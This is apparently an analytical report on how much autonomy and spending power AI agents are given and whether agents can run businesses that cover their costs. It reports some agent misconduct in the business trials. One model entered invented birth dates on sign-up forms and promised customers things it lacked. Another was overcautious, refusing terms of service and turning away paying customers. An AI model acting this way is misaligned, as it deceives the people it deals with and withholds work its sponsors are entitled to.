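A spending cap lets the sponsor delegate more decisions to the same agent. Suppose the first agent in the table, which is wrong 4% of the time, buys supplies for a restaurant. Most of its errors waste about $100, but one in 50 is a misplaced decimal point that wastes $10,000. The average error then costs $298, which is above the $200 threshold, so the restaurant should check every order. Now suppose the restaurant's payment system sends any order above $150 to a person to check. If an error can waste no more than the price of the order, no unchecked error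 can cost more than $150. That is below the threshold, so checking the smaller orders no longer pays.

If the restaurant places 1,000 orders a month and 950 of them are below the cap, it saves $3,800 in checking. It also lets through about 19 errors that a person would have caught, which together cost at most $2,850. The restaurant therefore saves money even if the agent doesn't improve. It should also set a monthly limit, because an agent stuck in a loop could place hundreds of $149 orders.

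Sponsors therefore have a commercial incentive to give agents discretion within limits, and to widen those limits as agents become more reliable. They don't have an incentive to remove the limits entirely, because as long as an agent sometimes makes mistakes and a person can catch some of them, checking pays when the possible loss is large enough. Removing the last limit would save a few dollars on rare, large decisions and expose the sponsor to the largest losses. Being free to spend $150 without asking also doesn't give an agent any claim to what it earns.

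### How much autonomy people grant

The best field data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. The study uses whole sessions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them.

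By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (from when the agent starts working to when it stops) compared with 5% for new users. This looks a lot like contingent delegation, since users stopped approving each step but could still step in.

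Factors other than trust could also explain this behavior. Anthropic notes that some people may have been changing a default they disliked, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

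The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The increase was steady across model releases, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. Among the company's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

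Claude Code also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation. Much of the asking was therefore about what the user wanted, so even a more reliable agent would still need to do some of it.

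In the wider sample, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. One reason may be that approving each step takes more time when there are hundreds of steps, even if complex tasks have higher stakes.

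Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the work before releasing it and undo most mistakes. Software errors often do little harm, so programmers reach the threshold early and can stop checking. We can't tell from the data whether an accountant or a pharmacist would do the same. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent, which makes approving every action even less practical.

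### Errors that repeat and losses that fall on others

The threshold treats each error as a separate event, but copies of the same agent can make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 shops order daily from one wholesaler through copies of an agent that gets 1% of orders wrong. If the errors are independent, the wholesaler receives about ten wrong orders a day and can correct them. If the errors share a cause, there might be 99 days without a problem and then 1,000 wrong orders in one morning. The average is the same, but the wholesaler may run out of stock or trucks, so each error does more damage.

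Hadfield and Koh cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when stocks lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse. A company that runs 1,000 copies of an agent has good reason to limit what they can do in total, but a shop that runs one copy has much less reason, because its own agent fails no more often than before.

When other people bear some of the losses, sponsors also have too little incentive to check. Suppose an error costs $500 and the sponsor pays $150 of it. At the original figures, a $4 check prevents $10 of expected damage but saves the sponsor only $3. The sponsor will skip the check unless the law or a contract makes it pay for more of the harm. A spending cap doesn't solve this, because the harm can be much larger than the purchase. A restaurant's agent could order the wrong cooking oil for $40 and make a customer with an allergy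 seriously ill.

Some of these losses don't involve errors. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. An agent can write a tailored letter to every employer in a city at almost no cost, which may well be in the applicant's interest. But if everyone does it, employers have to sort through far more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. The applicant has no reason to approve each letter, and a spending cap would hardly affect an agent that spends almost nothing. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for such actions or limiting their number, which would give users a reason to hold their agents back.

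## How much do agents control their own spending?

A cap limits how much an agent can spend, but the agent may still choose what to spend the money on. It can go to computing or to purchases from other companies. Agents already make many decisions about computing, although their sponsors pay for it and set the total budget. Purchases without a person's approval are newer, and nearly all of them are tiny.

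### Deciding how to use computing

An agent's compute budget is how much computing it may use, or how much money it may spend on computing. Within that budget, the hospital's stock agent could read routine messages with a cheap model and call an expensive one only when a shortage looks likely. It could reason briefly or at length before drafting an order. It could start three other agents, called sub-agents, to check one supplier each at the same time. It could also sleep longer, which would save money because it must reread its notes each time it wakes.

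*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a system that leaves some of these choices to a lead model. It receives a total budget for a problem, which it can't exceed, and decides how many workers to run and when to stop. On text problems each worker is a single call to a model, but on a programming benchmark it is an agent that makes many calls. The harness reports the balance each time the lead model uses another tenth of the budget, and tells it to finish once nine-tenths is gone. If the budget runs out anyway, the harness submits the latest worker's output, which may not be the output the lead model would have picked.

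A rational agent keeps going as long as it expects the next unit of computing to add more value than it costs:

$$\Delta p \times V > c$$

Here $V$ is the value of finishing the task, $c$ is the cost of the next step, and $\Delta p$ is how much that step raises the chance of success. Suppose fixing a bug is worth $20 and another attempt costs 70 cents. The attempt is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a fix by more than 3.5 percentage points. Money the agent has already spent doesn't matter. If it has spent $19 on the bug and can get a guaranteed fix for another $2, it should pay the $2, even though the total comes to $21.

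The rule becomes stricter when the budget can't cover every task, because spending on one task leaves less for the others. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives a model $10,000 to answer 500 questions and states the price of a web search. The model can search for every question at $20 a search, but for only one in five at $100, so it should then save its searches for the questions where they help most. One version of the prompt states how many searches the model can still afford, while another leaves the model to calculate this itself.

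To follow the rule, a model needs its remaining budget and a forecast of how much it will use. The remaining budget is easy to supply. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds a few lines before each step that show how much of each tool's budget the agent has used and how much is left. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tracks the remaining tool calls and model tokens separately, since an agent can run out of one with plenty of the other left.

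Forecasting spending is much harder. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five leading models working without a spending limit on box-pushing puzzles, research questions, real software problems and the management of a simulated warehouse. The researchers then replayed each record to the same model one step at a time. At each step, the model had to give a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible.

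In all four settings, every model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. This agrees with what Bai and colleagues found when they asked models to predict their token use on software problems. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they recognised failure only in the last fifth. An agent this optimistic can follow the stopping rule and still waste a lot of money. If it always predicts that another $2 will fix the $20 bug, it will keep going and might spend $50.

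Models that were better at the tasks weren't much better at forecasting their cost. On the software problems, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 72%, but its predicted ranges contained the true cost only 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 58% of the problems, and its ranges contained the true cost 44% of the time.

When Lin and colleagues stopped runs once the model declared the task impossible, they saved between 28% and 64% of the model tokens in failed runs. The success rate also fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the abandoned runs would have succeeded. Whether the savings justify the lost successes depends on what a success is worth. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks at $1 each and 40 of them fail. If early stopping saves 40% of the cost of the failures but loses three successes, it saves about $16, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth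 less than about $5. An agent fixing bugs worth $20 each should keep trying, even though most of the extra spending will go to runs that still fail.

Newer models may forecast better. The agents in *BAGEN* worked without a limit, so the study doesn't show whether a model would become more careful as its balance ran down. But a sponsor who can't rely on an agent to notice that a task is hopeless has a good reason to keep a hard limit outside the model. Developers can also write rules into the software for cutting an agent's costs as its balance falls, as in the Automaton, an agent funded by cryptocurrency.

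### How an x402 payment works

To buy something from another company, an agent needs a form of payment that software can use. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the most widely used of the new systems is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after 402 "Payment Required", a reply code that engineers set aside in 1997 for charging for web pages. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* explains that card fees made such small payments uneconomic, so websites turned to advertising.

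Suppose the stock agent wants an up-to-date list of recalled medicines that costs 2 cents. The documentation from Coinbase and Cloudflare's *x402* describe the same steps:

1. The agent requests the list from the seller's server, much as a browser requests a web page.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and states the price, the crypto token it accepts, which blockchain to use and the seller's address.
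3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer 2 cents in a stablecoin, nearly always USDC.
4. The agent sends the request again with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server checks the payment and puts it on the blockchain, often through a "facilitator", a company that submits the transfer and pays the transaction fee.
6. The server sends the list.

The exchange takes two requests and ends with a receipt, and the agent doesn't have to open an account or sign a contract, according to Polygon's *How it works*. *The Agent Economy* puts the minimum fee for a card payment at about 30 cents, 15 times the price of the list.

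The developer puts stablecoins in the agent's wallet, and the agent spends them as it works, without anyone approving each purchase. Hodge (2026) notes in *Who's Actually Paying?* that this process has no natural point for a person to review or hold a payment. The simplest way to cap spending is therefore to limit the wallet's balance, since an agent with $10 in its wallet can't lose more than $10. Getting money back is harder, and Visa acknowledges that there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong when agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour.

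The payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo have a competing system, the Machine Payments Protocol. According to the data company Dune, the agent authorises a spending limit at the start of a session and then makes many small payments without a separate blockchain transaction for each one.

### Spending mandates and cards

A wallet balance limits how much an agent can spend but not what it can buy. A spending mandate can limit both. It is a recorded permission that states what an agent may buy, for how much and until when. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is based on mandates. On 28 April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Google also released a version that lets agents pay while the user is away, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

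AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage, bought as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate states what the agent may buy and from which sellers, and the payment mandate states the budget and which card the agent may use. The user reads both on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, and signs them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids using a language model to run this screen, since an agent could otherwise misrepresent what the user was signing.

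At this stage the mandates are "open", because the basket is still empty. When the tickets go on sale, the merchant signs a basket with a definite price. The agent then prepares "closed" mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key. The merchant's software checks the basket against the user's limits, and the company that supplies the card details checks the payment. Both checks run in ordinary code, so an agent can't get past them with a persuasive argument. A merchant who doubts that the basket matches what the user wanted can make the user come back and confirm.

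AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. In the documentation's example, a mandate to buy a pair of limited-edition trainers lasts one hour. A mandate that lists items also covers only one checkout, so an agent can't use it as a recurring budget.

The checks protect the user only if the mandate reflects what the user wants. AP2's standard limits on a checkout name acceptable sellers and items, so the agent probably has to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of particular tickets. If the list includes seats behind a pillar and the user signs without reading it, buying those seats will pass every later check. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user would have formal authority over the purchase while the agent had real authority.

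OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) gives the agent less freedom. It connects an AI assistant to shops so that a user can buy something during a conversation. The assistant can find the product, fill the basket and pass on the payment details, but the user is there to approve the purchase, as with OpenAI's dots.

Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, points out that today's payment infrastructure is designed for a person who is present at the checkout and has little support for delegating authority to software. The card networks are adapting their existing systems. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Intelligent Commerce extend its card authorisation and fraud management to purchases that an agent starts. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent addresses the question of what the user authorised.

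In all of these systems, somebody other than the agent normally provides the money and can cut it off:

| System | Who provides the money | Who sets the cap | Who can stop the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | The developer, by filling the wallet | The developer, through the amount in the wallet | Anyone else who holds the wallet's keys |
| AP2 | The user, through a card or another payment method | The user, in the mandate | The card issuer or payment provider, until the mandate expires |
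| ACP | The user | The user, by approving each purchase | The user, by refusing |
| Card networks' schemes | The cardholder or the issuing bank | The cardholder and the issuing bank | The cardholder and the issuing bank |

Nobody could take back the money in an x402 wallet whose keys only the agent can use, although the developer could decline to add more. An agent can't have this control over a bank account, because banks check who their customers are.

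### What agents actually buy

Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain data, counted about 1,500 x402 payments by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, the blockchain where x402 is most active. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. Grigera Naón also reports that the median wait between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Chainalysis takes this as a sign that developers are paying for ongoing work rather than one-off experiments.

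But payment counts are easy to inflate. Because facilitators cover the transaction fees, people can send the same dollar between their own wallets millions of times at almost no cost. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They estimate that the fees totaled about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent per payment.

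Ling and colleagues traced where the wallets' money came from and where it went. They classed 21% of the payments as fictitious, because the payer and recipient were the same wallet or the money only circulated within a closed group. Most of these came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. Another 64% were between wallets that shared a source of funds or had suspiciously similar addresses. Only 15% of payments reached anyone outside such a group.

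An operator called lnpay accounts for almost a quarter of the total. Its funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's own account, and 98% of the money received there went back to the funder. Ling and colleagues don't conclude that this was deliberate deception, because a company that manages wallets for its customers might also move money internally. Even so, transfers within one company's system aren't evidence that an independent buyer wanted something.

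The amount of real trade is therefore very uncertain. The low estimate is $187,861, which went from apparently independent payers to services that the researchers could name. The high estimate is $20.3 million, the total that was not provably fictitious. The signs of growth that Chainalysis describes, short waits and repeated deposits, are also ambiguous, because a script that fills a group of wallets and starts them immediately would produce the same pattern.

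Test traffic is another problem. Developers testing a payment system have to make some payments, and a load test can make thousands. The address data in ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* fit this pattern. Of the 39,843 addresses that had ever paid, about half paid only once, while 446 made 87% of all payments. Visa and the data company Artemis tried to remove test payments and self-dealing, and arrived at a total of $15 million for x402 up to 21 April 2026. But they still counted 109.6 million transactions, so their filter was evidently much less strict than Ling and colleagues' classification.

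Even a real purchase might not involve AI, because an ordinary script can use x402 and leave the same record as an agent. x402 payments also look the same on the blockchain as other authorised transfers of USDC, so *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) treats its count as an upper bound.

Hodge, who works at the analytics company TRM Labs, tried to estimate the agents' share of $52.7 million in payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of this (about $154,000 to $1.9 million) looked like the work of agents, depending on how strict the test was. The tests are based on the assumption that agents pay varying prices while scripts repeat one price, so they would miss an agent that buys the same data every morning. Hodge concedes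 that this may make the estimates too low.

Cumulative totals also don't show declines in volume, because they only go up. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that monthly x402 volume peaked in late 2025 and then fell. Chainalysis's total for the third quarter is barely higher than Ling and colleagues' total for late June, which also suggests growth had slowed, though the two sources may count payments differently.

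More recently, AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* counted 3.15 million calls to agent services in the 30 days before 2 December 2026, worth $74,931 at list price. That total multiplies the calls to each service by its published price, so it doesn't measure money received. Some calls may be tests, some may never lead to a payment, and some sellers may be calling their own services. One service, which charges 2 cents per call, accounts for $36,668, about half of the total.

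If we take the $74,931 at face value anyway, it comes to roughly $900,000 a year. That is an average of 78 cents a month for each of the 96,056 services with measured usage, enough to pay for a little over an hour of work at the rate in Anthropic's coding example. Trends in this market are also unreliable. Between 25 November and 1 December, payments were down by about a third from the week before, but AgentMarketIndex's snapshot from 26 November shows them more than doubling. One service, X Pay, made up around 70% to 80% of the payments, so the count depends largely on that service's activity.

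Retail shopping is a far bigger market, but there is no good official measure of how much of it agents do. The US Census Bureau put online retail sales at about $1.2 trillion for 2024, without separating agents' purchases from people's. Adobe Analytics found that visits to US retail sites from AI services rose 393% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. These visits are mostly evidence of where people learn about products, since someone who follows a chatbot's link to a shop may still choose and pay in the usual way.

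Alipay, in China, has reported the largest number of transactions, announcing that its AI Pay service handled 120 million in one week. That is close to the total for x402 on Base since it began. However, the figure is Alipay's own, and it includes food and drink orders that people place through a chatbot. A customer who orders a milk tea this way delegates very little. The available figures suggest that agents take part in many purchases that people have already decided to make, but spend very little money on purchases that they choose themselves.

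## Can an agent run a business that covers its costs?

An agent needs customers to cover its costs. Since 2025, companies have given agents real shops, bank accounts and websites to test whether they can run a business, and nearly all of the agents have lost money. The main exception is a small chain of office vending machines, whose customers already worked in the building.

### The office shop

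In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to sell, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

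Claudius lost money, largely by charging too little. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free. Its largest loss came from metal cubes, which employees had started ordering as a joke and which Claudius sold for less than it had paid. After an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

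The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

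Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business started making money despite the manager, which used the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A separate agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise was more useful, probably because it had a different job.

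The agents still needed a lot of human help. A person had to check every purchase, because Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when the agents ran into problems. Claudius and its manager were once ready to sign a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until an employee told them it was illegal. US law has banned such contracts for onions since 1958.

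The amounts were also small. The manager's revenue target for one quarter was $15,000, or about $1,150 a week. At the 50% margin it required, hitting that target would have left about $580 a week for inference, human labour and all other costs except the goods. Anthropic gives no figure for inference, so we can't tell whether the profitable weeks would meet the full break-even condition.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was more enthusiastic. He told Fortune (2026) in June that humans probably couldn't run the vending machine much better. That may be true of choosing stock and setting prices. But Fortune also described the premise as a business with no human input, which doesn't match Anthropic's account of either phase.

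### The shop and the café

Andon Labs then tried businesses that pay rent and wages. It opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. According to blooloop, the company signed a three-year lease and left the rest to an agent called Luna, which advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired human staff. Luna had a budget of $100,000. It runs on Anthropic's models, works with several subordinate agents, and has access to the shop's bank account, email and security cameras.

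Schäfer reported in September, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, that the shop had less than $62,000 of its budget left after about four months. It had sold about 800 items for roughly $25,000, but the AI computing alone had cost about $26,000, so the shop would have lost money even if its goods, staff and premises had been free.

Luna's pricing probably didn't help. It charged $48 for a book whose label gave the regular price as $25. It also planned to have no price tags, so customers would have to ask it for each price over a telephone in the shop, but the employees overruled it and added them. Its memory was also unreliable. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of its own policy, which it had forgotten.

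The other business is Andon Café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. An agent called Mona, which then ran on Google's Gemini, managed it while human baristas served customers. Mona handled much of the setup well. It arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

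Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. It then suggested cooking them in an oven where they would probably have exploded. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it forgot to order bread in time, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blamed the limit on how much text the model could process at once, because Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fitted.

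By 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Three days later, the trade publication PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), which was wrong if "boomed" meant that the café was making money. Some of the spending was for setup, so the early losses didn't prove that the café would fail, but it was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the model tokens cost at least as much as it took in. Some of the early customers may have come only out of curiosity.

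Andon Labs expects both businesses to become profitable as models improve and points to their high rent and wages, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). These costs make the businesses harder to run profitably than a vending machine, but shops with human managers also pay rent and wages. Luna isn't obviously cheaper than a human manager either, since its computing cost about $6,500 a month, or $78,000 a year, which is enough to pay a salary.

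### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs removed rent and staff from its newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), published on 5 December 2026. Three of the strongest available models each started five online businesses. The models had to come up with the ideas themselves, and Andon Labs ranked them by profit.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to accept card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could start sub-agents but weren't supposed to get human help. They had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. They were not allowed to send sales messages to strangers. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

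All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, so they spent about $3,570. These figures don't include the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

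Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and filed 21 requests for human help. It also turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, but that this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data.

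The other models' results suggest that Astra's caution was justified, at least for this contest. Claude earned back only 41 cents of each dollar it spent, so spending more would have meant losing more. An agent that left all $5,000 in the bank would have beaten every model. But Astra couldn't have learned much from its own results. It spent about $325 on advertising, and at Claude's rate of one sale per $156 of spending, it could have expected about two sales. An agent that expects two sales will make none about one time in eight by chance.

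Claude was the only model that sold steadily. Most of its revenue came from funeral programmes printed or designed the same day ($338) and reports builders need to show that a house meets energy rules ($316). Neon needed the least help, and completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. But it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which Claude refused to do, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have.

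### The break-even sum with inference included

The inference cost is missing, so we have to assume a figure. Anthropic's example of a coding session costs $0.705 an hour, which would come to $54 over 77 hours. That is probably too low for an agent that builds a website, manages advertising and runs sub-agents. Andon Market's $26,000 over four months is about $9 an hour, or $684 over 77 hours, but Luna manages a whole shop.

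Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gives a figure between these. In that similar trial, seven agents used about $2,800 of inference in 72 hours. At that rate, each MMM-Bench business would have used about $428. Costs surely differed between models, but this rate is a reasonable basis for a rough calculation.

For Claude's five businesses together, the sum is

$$\$698 - \$1{,}711 - \$2{,}140 = -\$3{,}153$$

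where the first number is revenue, the second is what the agents spent and the third is the assumed inference. The average loss per business therefore rises from $203 to $631. Astra's rises from $89 to $517 and Neon's from $256 to $684. All 15 businesses together would have lost about $9,200, more than three times the published total. If a business with $1,000 kept losing money at Claude's rate, it would be bankrupt in about five days.

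Every sale in the trial came through Google Ads, which makes it possible to see where Claude's money went. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases. Eleven sales at that rate imply about 650 clicks, so Claude spent about $2.64 for each one, counting everything it bought. An average sale brought in $63. To break even before inference, it needed

$$\text{conversion rate} \times \$63 \geq \$2.64$$

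which means a conversion rate of about 4.2%. At 1.7%, a click brought in only $1.08. Faisal gives about 4% as the typical rate for businesses run by people, so Claude would still have lost about $14 per business if it had matched them. With the assumed inference included, it would have needed a rate of 9.4%. (This calculation assumes that extra sales would have added no delivery costs.)

The averages don't show how much results differed between products. Claude's energy-report business, Rescheck Desk, spent about $450 and sold four reports at $79 each. Two more sales would have made it profitable before inference costs. The funeral business spent $841 and made two sales at $169 each, so it would have needed three more. Claude's other five sales came from two businesses that spent about $65 per sale, and brought in about $44 in total. Those businesses would have needed much higher prices or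 much cheaper advertising, whatever their conversion rate.

### How much can 77 hours show?

The agents' losses don't show that people are better at starting a business, because a human entrepreneur with $1,000 and 77 hours might well have lost money too. New businesses often lose money at first, when they have no reviews and still have to set up a website and find out which advertisements work. Some of what the agents bought would have remained useful after the trial ended. The trial also took place just before Christmas, which probably helped some products and hurt others.

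A longer trial would matter most for products that people buy repeatedly. Claude's 11 sales covered about two-fifths of its spending. If every customer had bought the same thing a second time, and half had bought it a third time, the businesses would have roughly broken even before inference costs. Repeat purchases at that rate seem plausible for energy reports, since a builder needs a new one for each house, but much less so for products sold to families after a funeral. A longer trial would also use more inference, and an agent working nonstop would have to earn over $5 an hour to cover it.

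The sample is small, but bad luck probably doesn't explain Claude's losses. If sales arrive independently, Claude's 11 sales are consistent with a long-run average of about 5 to 20 per 77 hours, but it needed 27 to break even before inference costs. The differences between the models are less certain. One business accounts for about half of Claude's total loss and another for more than half of Astra's, so a second trial could easily produce different averages.

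### Would cheaper models be enough?

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of running these businesses fell at the same rate, the assumed $428 would become $33 after one year and less than $3 after two. Claude's average loss would fall from $631 to $236 and then to about $205. Lower running costs could not reduce the loss below $203, because that part comes from spending more on customers than they paid.

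Andon Market has the same problem. If its computing had cost a thirteenth as much, the shop would have saved $24,000 in its first four months, but its budget would still have fallen by at least $14,000, instead of about $38,000. Part of that $14,000 may have paid for furnishings and unsold stock.

Actual bills may also fall more slowly than the benchmark trend suggests. Epoch AI estimates the cost of matching a result that some model has already achieved, and none of these models has yet started a profitable business. A sponsor who wants better results will probably switch to a newer, more expensive model or let the agent do more work, instead of running the old model for less.

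Better models could help more by increasing revenue. If inference cost a thirteenth as much a year from now and an agent converted 5% of clicks, with prices and advertising costs unchanged, each of Claude's businesses would make a profit of about $35 in 77 hours. At a 4% conversion rate, each would lose about $47. These results are close enough to zero that fairly modest improvements could turn a loss into a profit. Andon Labs also concludes that models are getting close to running a profitable business on their own, and the office shop went from steady losses to regular profits within a year.

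### Doing the work and finding customers

An agent's business can fail because the agent does the work badly or because potential customers never hear about it. Some tests measure only the first problem. The Remote Labor Index, launched in October 2025, measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can complete to an acceptable standard. The best agent completed 2.5% at launch, but that score is more than a year old and is a poor guide to current models. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could support itself as a freelancer, because the test gives it work that someone has already defined, while a real freelancer must first persuade a client to hire them.

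Simulated businesses can make finding customers look easier than it is. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in MMM-Bench.

The real trials show both kinds of weakness. The café's eggs, Luna's forgotten policy and the cubes that Claudius sold at a loss were failures at the work itself. Better memory and stricter procedures should reduce these mistakes, as they did in the office shop. The newer agents could already build a website, take payments and produce something that strangers would pay $169 for, but they had more trouble attracting enough buyers. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent with the same trouble. It improved an existing phone app but spent most of its day looking for a way to reach new users.

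Some of this difficulty would remain even if agents became excellent at their work. An agent can write an advertisement for a few cents, but it has to pay Google for each click, as a human competitor does. If millions of agents can produce the same funeral programme cheaply, they will compete for the same few customers, and the price of those clicks may go up. Cheap labour is less of an advantage when most of the cost is advertising.

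A sponsor can avoid part of this problem by giving the agent a business that already has customers. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, has bought three small digital businesses and put a network of agents called Steve-001 in charge of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue has risen by 127.7% at one business and is still 3% below its level at the time of purchase at the second. The third is too new to judge. These results come from Skyfall and cover only revenue, so they don't show whether the agents made a profit after advertising and inference costs, or enough profit to repay the purchase price.

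Skyfall's agents also aren't independent. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. The company had planned to spend up to $1 million on its first acquisition. An existing business may be the easiest place for an agent to cover its costs, but investors who pay that much for a customer base will expect to keep the profits.

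## Can trading pay for an agent?

Trading seems a natural source of income for software. It doesn't require finding customers, which was the hardest part for the online businesses in Andon Labs' trial. An exchange almost always has someone willing to buy or sell, so an agent can open a position and close it a minute later. Crypto exchanges never close, and they credit profits and debit losses almost at once. An agent needs no premises or inventory and can start with a few hundred dollars, but whether trading covers its costs depends heavily on how much money it has to trade with.

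### How much capital an agent needs

Suppose an agent costs $10 a day to run, or $3,650 a year, and its sponsor gives it $36,500 to invest in stocks. To pay for itself, the agent has to beat the market by 10 percentage points a year:

$$\text{required return above the market} = \frac{\text{yearly operating cost}}{\text{capital}} = \frac{\$3{,}650}{\$36{,}500} = 10\%$$

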